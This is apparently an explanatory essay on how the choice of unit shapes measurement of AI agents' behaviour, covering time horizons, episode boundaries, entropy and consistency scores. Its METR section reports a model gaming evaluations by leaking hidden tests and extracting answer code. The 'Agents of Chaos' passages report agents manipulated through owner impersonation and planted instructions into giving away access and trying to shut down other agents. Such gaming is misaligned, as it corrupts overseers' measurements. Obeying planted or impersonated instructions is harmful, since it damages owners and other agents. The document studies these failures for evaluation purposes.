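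The choice of curve matters most for people who need very reliable agents. If an agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, its 99% horizon is about 4 minutes under a constant failure rate and about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Ord points out that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence. A shop that needs 99% of refunds to go through correctly would learn more from testing the agent on many refunds than from extrapolating a horizon.

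### When a completed task is a cheat

Task length is only useful if evaluators agree on which tasks the agent completed. For example, if a kettle refund counts as complete when the shop's payment database shows a £38 refund, an agent with access to the database could add that entry itself without sending any money. Evaluators might then disagree about whether it completed the task.

METR (2026) encountered many such cases when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it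 had tested with the same basic harness. Its estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

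The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, even though they all come from the same model and the same runs. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming work it never did. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. METR also thinks the prompt and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon on a more carefully worded test.

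The standard rule, which counts detected cheating as failure, makes the most sense for someone deciding what work to hand over to an agent, because a faked result is no use to them. The estimate still depends on METR catching the cheating, since any cheated attempts it misses count as successes. The rule is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model could be, because a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it without cheating.

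### Too few long tasks

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

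METR can estimate an agent's time horizon precisely only if the agent completes some tasks and fails others that are a little longer. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original set, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The analysis adds uncertainty too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and the correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%.

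METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five chosen tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks are too few to plot a useful curve of success against task length, but an evaluator can examine each one closely.

In newer METR results published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that bear on AI research and found that these abilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news outlet The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that METR's updated set includes much longer tasks than before.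 These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longer tasks are estimates, so the time a person would have needed remains uncertain.

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but they would not make the tests resemble ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, and that goals can change while people work on them. If a client changes the goal on the third day of a project, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent failed the old task or started a new one.

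### Where an episode begins and ends

In the kettle example, an evaluator can start each episode fresh by clearing the conversation and restoring the shop's database. An agent that works for days may keep notes, change files and deal with people who remember what it did. Clearing the conversation doesn't erase the notes, the file changes or those people's memories.

When Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary, the agent continues the same work, so the summary is a poor place to end an episode. A mistake in the summary also carries forward, such as listing store credit when the customer had asked for a card refund. If the agent later fails, the summary may have caused it. To check, an evaluator could restart the agent from that point with the full history, if it still fits in the context window, and see whether the mistake disappears.

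A subagent, which the main agent starts to do part of its work, may begin with no history except its instructions, so each run looks like a new episode. Suppose the shop's agent sends a subagent to read the refund policy, the subagent misreads it, and the main agent then refunds too much. An evaluator who counts both runs as episodes will record two failures from one misreading. To measure how often customers receive the right refund, the evaluator should treat the subagent's run as part of the main agent's episode. A developer who wants to test the subagent alone can still give it fixed instructions and count each run separately.

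The effects of persistent memory are easier to see in a real deployment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) put six agents on a live Discord server for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and files that persisted between conversations, and they could schedule their own jobs. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to manipulate them, and the paper describes 16 cases.

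In one case, an attacker changed his display name to match that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent, then messaged Ash in a channel where the two had never talked. Ash believed he was its owner, changed its own name, overwrote the files in its workspace and gave away administrator access. The conversation was new to the model, but Ash still had its old files and permissions, which is why the attack could do so much damage. An evaluator who counted each channel as an episode would have to restore those files between episodes, or the next episode would begin with an agent the attacker had already altered.

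Some failures in the study spanned more than one conversation. A user persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" and store it in an online document. The user later added harmful instructions to the document, which led Ash to try to shut down other agents. Restoring Ash's files would not have removed those instructions. In another case, repeated email attachments of about 10 megabytes and growing memory files eventually disabled an agent's email server. No single message caused that failure, so an evaluator who scored each message separately could have missed it.

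The same behaviour can also pass or fail depending on what counts as one episode. One researcher made escalating demands of the agent Ash over a real privacy violation, and Ash refused more than twelve times before giving in. Scoring each demand separately would record mostly refusals, even though the exchange as a whole was a failure. The whole exchange is the better unit for an owner whose data are at risk from a persistent attacker.

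Other agents had no clear stopping point. A researcher set up Ash and another agent, Flux, to relay messages to each other, which they did for about an hour before both ended their scheduled jobs. Their messages also linked two records that an evaluator might otherwise have treated as separate. The agents in the study readily started background processes with no stopping condition. If a user asks an agent to set up such a process, the process keeps running after the agent confirms the setup and the turn ends.

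An evaluator could divide the record into days, which makes it easy to compare agents but may separate a request from its consequences. Following each request until its effects end keeps them together, but some processes will still be running when the study finishes, and statisticians call these observations censored. If a process has run for 30 hours without a fault by then, the evaluator knows that it lasted at least 30 hours and should not record it as completed or failed. The agent itself may also change during the study. The study's timeline includes an upgrade on 8 February, six days after the agents went live, so results from before and after that date may come from different systems.

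### When an evaluator cannot see the whole run

Evaluators can make these choices only if they can link the parts of a run. Anthropic could not do this on its public API, and it chose not to try to infer how thousands of customers had built their agents. It analysed single tool calls instead, so it could apply the same measure to very different systems but could not see how separate actions combined. For example, two £38 refunds to the same customer might each look acceptable when together they would be a mistake.

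Anthropic used the length of turns in Claude Code to study how long the agent worked without human intervention. The longest turns, one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length, but turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th. Anthropic considers this normal for a fast-growing product, because new users have less experience and give the agent less freedom.

Turn length depends on users as well as on the agent, because a turn can end when Claude finishes, when it stops to offer a choice of approaches, or when the user interrupts it. Turn length also measures elapsed time, whereas METR's horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a 45-minute turn could contain several hours' worth of human programming or almost no progress. A user who divides a day's project into fifty messages will produce fifty short turns. Counting sessions, as Anthropic did in its later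 study of Claude Code, would keep those messages together, but a project that continues in a new session the next morning would still count twice.

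## Why can a badly chosen unit make orderly behaviour look random?

The unit of analysis also affects how predictable an agent looks. Suppose a coding agent works through a list of bugs and tests each attempted fix. On every bug, the first two attempts fail. After the first failure, the agent retries, adjusting its fix but keeping the same approach. After the second, it changes its approach, and the new approach always works. After 100 bugs, the log contains 200 failed tests, of which 100 were followed by a retry and 100 by a change of approach.

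The agent will seem to retry at random, about half the time, if an evaluator counts each failed test as one observation. When the two failures on each bug are counted together as one observation, all 100 observations show a retry followed by a change. A developer who saw only the first result might try to make the agent more consistent, although it already follows a fixed rule. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies treat only a model's final output as its behaviour, and evaluators who do this would not see the retries at all.

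### Counting the uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possible events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The agent's choice has an entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin toss, if we count each failure separately. The entropy falls to zero, meaning the outcome is certain, if we group the failures in pairs from the start of each bug.

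An agent that chooses at random still looks random when its choices are counted in pairs. If it tossed a coin after each failure, it would produce four kinds of pair equally often: two retries, two changes, a retry then a change, and a change then a retry. That is two bits per pair, or one bit per choice, the same as when choices are counted singly. Counting in pairs can therefore distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one that chooses at random.

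Each pair also has to start at the first failure on a bug. Suppose the log does not mark where one bug ends and the next begins, so the evaluator starts each pair at a randomly chosen failure. Half of the pairs will contain a retry and then a change. The other half will start at the second failure on a bug and contain a change, then a retry on the next bug. Because the two kinds of pair are equally likely, the entropy is one bit per pair, or half a bit per choice.

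| How the evaluator counts | Agent that follows the rule | Agent that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| One failure at a time | 1 bit per choice | 1 bit per choice |
| Pairs from the start of each bug | 0 bits | 1 bit per choice |
| Pairs from a random failure | 0.5 bits per choice | 1 bit per choice |

If the evaluator started every pair at a second failure, the entropy would again be zero, because every pair would be a change followed by a retry. But each pair would join the end of one bug to the start of another, so low entropy alone does not show that a unit's boundaries match those of the agent's work.

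The evaluator could also keep counting single failures and ask how much some other fact helps to predict the choice. *Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about one event, Y, once another, X, is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x).

In the log above, retries and changes strictly alternate, so the agent's previous choice is enough to predict the next one. Suppose instead that the first retry fixes half of the bugs, so those bugs produce only one failed test each. Retries now make up two-thirds of all choices, and the entropy of a single choice is 0.92 bits. A change is always followed by a retry on the next bug, but after a retry, the next failure is equally likely to be the second on the same bug or the first on a new one. Knowing the previous choice therefore still leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty on average. That uncertainty disappears if we know whether the failure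 is the first or second on the current bug.

The agent's rule is the same in both logs. In the first log, the previous choice could perfectly substitute for the number of failures only because every bug happened to produce two failures.

### Skinner's test for a unit

B. F. Skinner proposed a solution to this problem for animal behaviour in a 1935 paper, *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*, and again in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). He started from the observation that an animal almost never makes exactly the same movement twice. A unit defined by a complete description of one movement might never occur again, so researchers could not use it to predict anything. Skinner later summed up the paper as arguing that a reflex "was not something that could be observed on a given occasion", in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces from *Recent Issues.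 Chapter 12* (2019). A unit has to be a class of events that share some property and differ in others, and the difficulty is choosing that property.

Skinner's main example was a rat that presses a lever for food. A rat can press a lever in countless ways, but Skinner counted them all as the same response. The rate of pressing then changed smoothly, for example when he stopped rewarding it. If he had counted only presses made in one particular way, the rate would have looked erratic, because he would have left out many responses that belonged to the same process. A definition can also be too broad or group events by an irrelevant property. Skinner's example is all movements that shift an animal's centre of gravity to the north, which include unrelated activities.

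For Skinner, a unit is justified when measurements made with it change in an orderly way. He contrasts this with the more obvious aim of describing each event as precisely as possible. Researchers can always add detail to a description, so aiming for precision gives them no stopping point. They can instead stop where the curve of their measurements is smoothest, because it becomes less smooth if they specify more or less than the right set of properties.

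Skinner judged order by looking at curves rather than calculating entropy, but his method leads to the same conclusion about the coding agent. If an evaluator plots the share of retries against each failure's position within its bug, the share drops from 100% at the first failure to zero at the second. Pooling all the failures hides this rule, because the share is then 50% throughout the log.

The test also applies to the names that evaluators give to behaviour. Skinner warned that everyday words do not automatically refer to real units. An observer may say that a child "hides" from a dog, but the word covers many different movements, and another observer may use it for a different set. Skinner required researchers to define the class and then show that it is related to something else in an orderly way. Evaluators need to do the same for words such as "exploring", "debugging" and "giving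 up" before counting them in an agent's log. Even "retry" is ambiguous if one evaluator includes small changes of approach and another does not.

Skinner accepted that the members of a class are not perfectly interchangeable. In his experiments, it made some difference whether the rat had learned to press in the light or in the dark, although researchers could see this only by separating the two cases. In a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces from *Cumulative Record. Chapter 23* (2023), he also suggested that the notion of a unit of response might be at fault, and that a final account might treat behaviour as continuous.

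The argument comes from the behavioural sciences, and using it to choose units for AI agents extends it. Cherep and colleagues cite *The Behavior of Organisms*, but they don't specify in their proposal how to divide the record. An evaluator who borrows Skinner's test therefore still has to show that it works on agents' logs.

### Long units and short ones

Skinner's test does not specify how much time a unit should cover. *What Counts as Behavior?* (Baum, 2013) argues that a unit should be long enough to include the consequences that control the behaviour. Someone who flips a light switch may want to see or to warn a prowler. The movement is the same either way, so an observer needs to know what it achieves. A photograph of a man with an open book cannot show whether he is reading, daydreaming or pretending to read. If he later comments on the book, the observer can be more confident that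 he was reading.

An agent that reruns a failed test without changing any code might be checking whether the test is unreliable, or it might be stuck in a loop. A check is more likely if the agent gets the same result and then edits the code, while a loop is more likely if it runs the test ten more times. An evaluator who labels only the single step has to guess which it was.

Baum notes that observing for longer makes the observer more certain about what the activity achieves but less certain about its exact form, because the man with the book also turns pages, scratches his head and looks up. A unit that covers a whole bug, for example, shows that the agent fixed it but does not show the order in which the agent opened files.

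Behaviour analysts call Baum's approach *molar*. The opposing *molecular* approach explains behaviour through individual responses and the events immediately around them. Its supporters can point out that many consequences follow immediately. In the kettle refund, the rejected request and the step after it are enough to explain the agent's correction. According to a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, Skinner described a response such as pressing a lever as "a kind of behavioral atom" and close to a minimal unit, though he could break even that response into parts.

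Baum's own paper contains some of the best evidence for short units. Animals often respond in bursts separated by pauses. The response rate is fairly constant within a burst, but the hourly rate varies with how long the animal pauses. By Skinner's test, the burst is the better unit for studying how fast the animal responds, because the hourly rate includes time spent doing something else. An agent's hourly rate of tool calls could mislead in the same way if the agent spends part of each hour waiting for a long program to finish.

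Baum recommends analysing the same behaviour at several time scales, rather than always using long units, because every activity is made up of shorter activities. A pigeon with two keys to peck may seem to use only one if an observer watches for a few seconds, but over hours it switches between them. For agents, his rule is most useful for setting a minimum length of observation. If a claim is about how an agent deals with failed tests, each observation should last long enough to show what the agent did about the failure and whether it worked. But a developer who wants to stop a wrong payment needs to examine the step that makes it, however short.

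Baum's view is difficult to apply to AI agents for two reasons. First, he holds that only whole living organisms behave, so he would presumably reject the comparison. His point about consequences does not depend on this, because a program's record can be ambiguous for the same reason a photograph can. Second, much of what an agent does is write text. Simon (2025), in *On the Units of Analysis in Verbal Behavior*, treats how to divide a continuous flow of speech into measurable units as a question that is still open, even for people.

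### When events can safely share a label

Evaluators usually group similar events in a log under one label, such as "failed test", and count the labels. Probability theory gives an exact condition for when this grouping is harmless, provided that the original events form a *Markov chain*, where the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

The less tidy bug log is a Markov chain with three states: a first failure, a second failure and a pass. After a first failure, the agent retries and is equally likely to pass or fail again. After a second failure, it tries a new approach, which always passes. It then moves to the next bug, where its first attempt always fails.

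Now suppose the evaluator merges the first and second failures into a single state called "failure". The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved when a merged chain is still a Markov chain, whatever state the original chain starts in. For every pair of groups A and B, all the states in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, then the sum

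Σ pᵢⱼ, taken over all states j in B,

must be the same for every state i in A.

The merged bug log fails this condition. The agent passes its next test half the time after a first failure (one that follows a pass) and always after a second. Because there are two passes for every three failures, the evaluator would report that the agent passes its next test two-thirds of the time after a failure, which is wrong for both kinds of failure. Predicting what follows a failure in the merged record also requires knowing the result before it, whereas in the original chain the current state was enough.

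Merging the two kinds of failure would not harm predictions of passes if every attempt had the same chance of working. Suppose retries and new approaches each succeed half the time, and the agent treats a third failure on a bug like a first and a fourth like a second. Both kinds of failure are then equally likely to lead to a pass, so the condition holds. An evaluator who wanted to predict whether the agent would retry or change its approach would still need to label the two kinds of failure separately. Whether two events can share a label therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to predict.

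Researchers can also put more history into each state, for example by replacing "failed test" with "second failed test on this bug". Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2024), in *A Markovian dynamics for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior across scales*, did this on a larger scale for a small worm looking for food. They included the worm's recent movements in each state and chose the states that best predicted its future movements. With these states, a simple Markov model produced motion effectively indistinguishable from a real worm's over a range of time scales.

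### Predicting fruit flies

A large study of fruit flies shows how much order a model with a short memory can miss. For *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016) filmed 59 male flies for an hour each as they walked around a nearly featureless arena. A program sorted the images by posture and movement and found 117 actions that the flies repeated, such as grooming the right wing. The researchers did not define these actions in advance. They counted a transition whenever a fly switched from one action to another, and recorded about 640,000 transitions in total.

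Berman and colleagues first made a table of the probability that each action would follow each other action. If the flies' behaviour were a Markov chain, in which the next action depends only on the present one, this table would also determine how well the present action predicted the action any number of transitions later. The table's eigenvalues give the rates at which those predictions should fade. For these flies, the slowest fading should have had a characteristic time of about 29 transitions, so a fly's present action should have barely helped to predict its action 100 transitions later.

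In the actual record, the present action still helped to predict behaviour about 1,000 transitions later. Berman and colleagues shuffled the order of the actions to measure how much structure would appear by chance, and found that the real record had more. They concluded that internal states like hunger, which the cameras could not see, influenced the flies' actions over long periods.

The researchers then looked for the best way to group the 117 actions. Let S(n) be the fly's action after n transitions, and let Z be the group to which that action belongs. I(Z;S(n+τ)) is the *mutual information* between the group and the action τ transitions later, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the later action. Berman and colleagues chose groups that maximised

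I(Z;S(n+τ)) − β I(Z;S(n)).

The first term rewards groups that predict the future, and the second penalises groups that keep a lot of detail about the present. Raising β favours a simpler description.

No single grouping was best for every purpose. Fine groups helped predict what a fly would do next, while coarse groups were enough for predicting the more distant future. The groups also formed a hierarchy. When Berman and colleagues allowed more groups, the new ones mostly subdivided the old ones. This hierarchy reflected the flies' behaviour rather than the method, which solved the problem separately for each number of groups and could have grouped the actions differently each time. With six groups, the actions fell into categories such as idling, walking and movements of the front of the body.

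A later analysis, *Exploring a strongly non–Markovian animal behavior* (2020), reduced roughly 100 actions to two groups, chosen only to preserve the relation between one action and the next. The resulting two-symbol record still had measurable correlations over 1,000 transitions, so merging the actions had not made the behaviour memoryless. A hidden Markov model, in which unseen states produce the visible actions, would need effectively infinitely many hidden states to reproduce the record exactly.

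The best pair of groups also depended on the exact question, even with the same kind of data. When the researchers asked which two groups best predicted the full future action, the groups were almost exactly moving and idle. In the later analysis, which treated the present and future actions symmetrically, one group contained fairly rapid movements and the other contained walking and idling.

Evaluators could run similar checks on agents by measuring how much an agent's present action reveals about its action one step later, ten steps later and so on. According to *Behavioral sequences across multiple animal species in the wild*, the behaviour may have one characteristic time scale if this information decays exponentially, but may involve processes at many time scales if it follows a power law, which falls much more slowly in the long run. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical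 Markov models of behavior*, also look for time scales, using eigenvalues to find them in a model of behaviour.

A fly's hunger is invisible on film, but much of what an agent carries from one step to the next is text in its prompt, which an evaluator may be able to read. To test whether an agent's choice depends on an error message from 50 steps earlier, the evaluator can remove the message, run the agent again and see whether the choice changes.

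### Empty order and false order

An evaluator can always make behaviour look predictable by using a coarse enough unit. If the evaluator merges retries and changes of approach into a single class, "responds to the failure", then the bug-fixing agent and the agent that tosses a coin both do the same thing after every failure, and both have an entropy of zero. Kemeny and Snell's condition does not rule this out, because merging all the states of a chain into one always satisfies it.

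The solution is to keep the thing being predicted fixed while changing the unit. In the bug log, the evaluator wants to predict whether the agent will retry or change its approach. The information that a unit U gives about that choice, Y, is

I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U).

In the tidy log, knowing whether a failure is the first or second on a bug gives one bit of information about the rule-following agent's choice and none about the coin-tossing agent's. The class "responds to the failure" gives no information about either agent's choice. A prediction that the agent will respond somehow is always correct but would not help a developer decide when to intervene.

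The opposite danger is finding order that does not exist. Suppose an agent fails ten tests and tosses a coin after each one to decide whether to retry or make a change. There are 512 ways to divide ten failures into two groups, if one group may be empty, and exactly one of them will put all the retries in one group and all the changes in the other. An evaluator who tries 100 different divisions, using criteria such as the time of day or the length of the file, has about a 20% chance of finding a rule that perfectly fits this random behaviour. With 20 failures, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

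Long units create false order even without a deliberate search. Suppose an evaluator has 100 examples and tries to predict an agent's next choice from its previous ten. If the agent chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, and about 91 of the examples will have a sequence that appears only once. Each of those sequences has only one recorded outcome, so it seems to predict that outcome perfectly. The conditional entropy calculated from these examples will be close to zero, although its true value is one bit.

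Baum describes a related problem with a hypothetical rat whose lever sometimes produces food and sometimes water. Suppose some presses are longer than others, and the long ones become more frequent when there is more water. Baum finds it plausible that the rat has two activities, pressing for water and pressing for food, but considers this explanation circular because the only evidence for the division is the pattern it is supposed to explain.

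Berman and colleagues used shuffling to find how much structure chance alone would produce. Shuffling is a good defence against chance patterns if the evaluator repeats the entire search for units on the shuffled choices. If that search finds equally good rules, the original rule is little evidence of orderly behaviour. Testing the chosen unit on new data is a further safeguard.

More data helps only if it comes from the same kind of behaviour. The 2020 fly analysis notes that a single fly's behaviour changes if researchers observe it for much longer, while combining data from many flies may hide differences between individuals. The same problem arises if an evaluator combines logs from before and after a model update. If the old version always retried and the new one always changes its approach, a log with equal numbers of decisions from each will show a 50% retry rate, which describes neither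 version.

### Randomness that no unit removes

Some of an agent's unpredictability is real. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely text. The same agent with the same history can therefore retry on one occasion and change its approach on another. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) lists modelling and managing the uncertainty of agents' behaviour as a research direction.

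*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that the unit of measurement for a language model should be a distribution of choices, not a single choice. At a minimum, it says researchers should report how many times they sampled the model, at what temperature, and how often each response appeared. It also recommends recording the exact model, date and prompt, because a company can change the system behind an interface without telling users.

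Repeated sampling shows how much uncertainty a better unit could remove. An evaluator can restore an agent to the moment just after a failed test, with the same prompt and files, and let it choose 100 times. If it retries in about 50 of them, the choice is as random as a coin toss, and no way of cutting up the earlier record will make it more predictable. In mathematical terms, if U is any unit that the evaluator works out from the history before the choice, then

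H(Y|U) ≥ H(Y|full history).

Most real agents probably fall somewhere between following a fixed rule and choosing at random. Suppose that every bug again produces two failures, and that the agent retries 90% of the time after the first and changes its approach 90% of the time after the second. Across all failures, the agent still retries half the time, which gives one bit of uncertainty. Separating first failures from second failures reduces this to 0.47 bits. If repeated sampling from the same point also gives 0.47 bits, slightly more than half of the apparent randomness came from the choice of unit and the rest from the agent. A lower temperature could reduce only the agent's share.

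Random variation can also have structure. *Order in spontaneous behavior* describes tethered flies kept under constant conditions. The timing of their turns in flight varied a great deal, but it did not look like simple random noise. It followed a fractal pattern, with similar irregularity at short and long time scales. A researcher who knew this pattern still could not predict each turn exactly. Similarly, an evaluator may be unable to predict a single retry by an agent but still be able to predict how often retries occur and whether they cluster.

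## How much of the variation between an agent's runs depends on the unit?

Sampling repeatedly from one point in a log shows how random a single choice is. Most users care about something larger, such as whether the agent would handle the same request the same way tomorrow. An evaluator can test this by running the whole task several times, but must then decide what makes two runs alike. They could share an outcome, a mix of actions or an exact sequence of actions, and they can match perfectly by one of these standards and poorly by another.

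Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA they used 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or running code. From τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk, they used 26 tasks and left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times.

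Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that the model always picked the most likely next piece of text. The runs still differed. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny change in one probability can change the agent's next action. On GAIA, web pages can also change between runs. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so these models ran with their default settings, and some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.

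### Agreement on the outcome

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at the same task. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, the score is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. For example, an agent that approves a refund three times and denies it twice for the same customer under the same policy scores 0.04 on that task.

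The formula compares runs within each task rather than pooling all the runs. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. One always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its score would approach 0.04 as the number of runs grew. A developer could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second has no tasks on which it reliably succeeds.

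Five runs make the second agent look more consistent than it is, because some tasks will come out five to nil or four to one by luck. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task and the evaluator runs it K times, the expected score for that task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The second agent would therefore score about 0.23 on average with five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty, so consistency scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

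Rabanser and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, explains that the earlier formula gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three, and the total was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of the earlier version of the work, reported a range of 30% to 75% across models. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over the two benchmarks. The new formula doesn't account for the whole change, because the researchers also added newer models and closed loopholes that had let agents look up GAIA's answers.

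### The same actions in a different order

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes, so Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions. Their frequency measure ignores order. It calculates what share of a run's actions belongs to each type, then compares the shares in two runs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average and H is entropy, the divergence is

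JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

In bits, this is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The order measure divides the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) by the length of the longer sequence. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average of its measure over every pair of runs of the same task, so higher scores mean closer agreement.

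Suppose a coding agent fixes the same bug twice. In one run it searches, opens a file, edits it and tests the result. In the other it opens the file before searching, then edits and tests. Each action makes up a quarter of both runs, so their action frequencies are identical. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions among four actions, so they score only 0.5 on order. If the evaluator merges "search" and "open" into a single action, "locate", both runs become "locate, locate, edit, test" and match fully on both measures.

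The merger hides how the agent found the file. In one run it may have searched for the error message and opened the file that came up, while in the other it may have guessed at a file, found nothing useful and then searched. A developer who wants the bug fixed may not care which happened. But if the guessed file contained customers' private data, an auditor may need to know that the agent opened it.

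Longer units can make runs look less similar. If the evaluator treats each pair of steps as one action, the runs share "edit, test" but begin differently, so even the frequency score falls.

| What counts as one action | Agreement on frequency | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, with "search" and "open" merged | 1 | 1 |
| Each step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each pair of steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The whole run | 0 | 0 |

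The agent did the same things in every row. Merging labels can never lower either score. Any edits that turned one sequence into the other before the merge still do so afterwards, and merging types cannot make the two sequences' shares of each type less alike. A consistency score therefore means little without the list of actions behind it. If the label is only the tool's name, two different Python programs count as the same action.

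### What the scores show

All 15 agents were more consistent in how often they took each action than in the order of their actions. Princeton reports that the agents' average consistency scores over the two benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for frequency and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when". They conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them, and that reliability will require more stable planning.

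The definitions guarantee part of this result. The order score can never be higher than the frequency score, because any difference in how often the actions occur also takes edits to remove. The gap can also appear when no actions change places. If the agent replaces its test with another edit, so that the second run goes "search, open, edit, edit", the runs score 0.84 on frequency and 0.75 on order. If the second run instead repeats the original four steps twice, the frequency score is 1 and the order score is 0.5. The gaps for the 15 agents were between 0.09 and 0.19, and replaced actions or differences in run length could account for much of them.

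An evaluator could isolate the effect of order by shuffling the actions within each run, much as Berman and colleagues did with their flies, and recalculating the order score. If the real runs scored no higher than the shuffled ones, the agent's ordering would be no more consistent than chance.

The scores also depend on the benchmark, as the table below shows for three models. The τ-bench rows come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The GAIA rows come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Each model's GAIA row is inferred by finding the scores that, when averaged with the model's τ-bench scores, reproduce a row of Princeton's overall ranking.

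| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Frequency | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but the outcome and order consistency scores barely changed and the frequency score fell. On τ-bench, all three scores rose. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar contrast across the other models, with moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier at an airline desk with a fixed set of tools than in open-ended work on the web. The two benchmarks also offer different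 tools, so their lists of actions differ, and some of the contrast in the frequency and order scores may come from how finely those lists divide the work.

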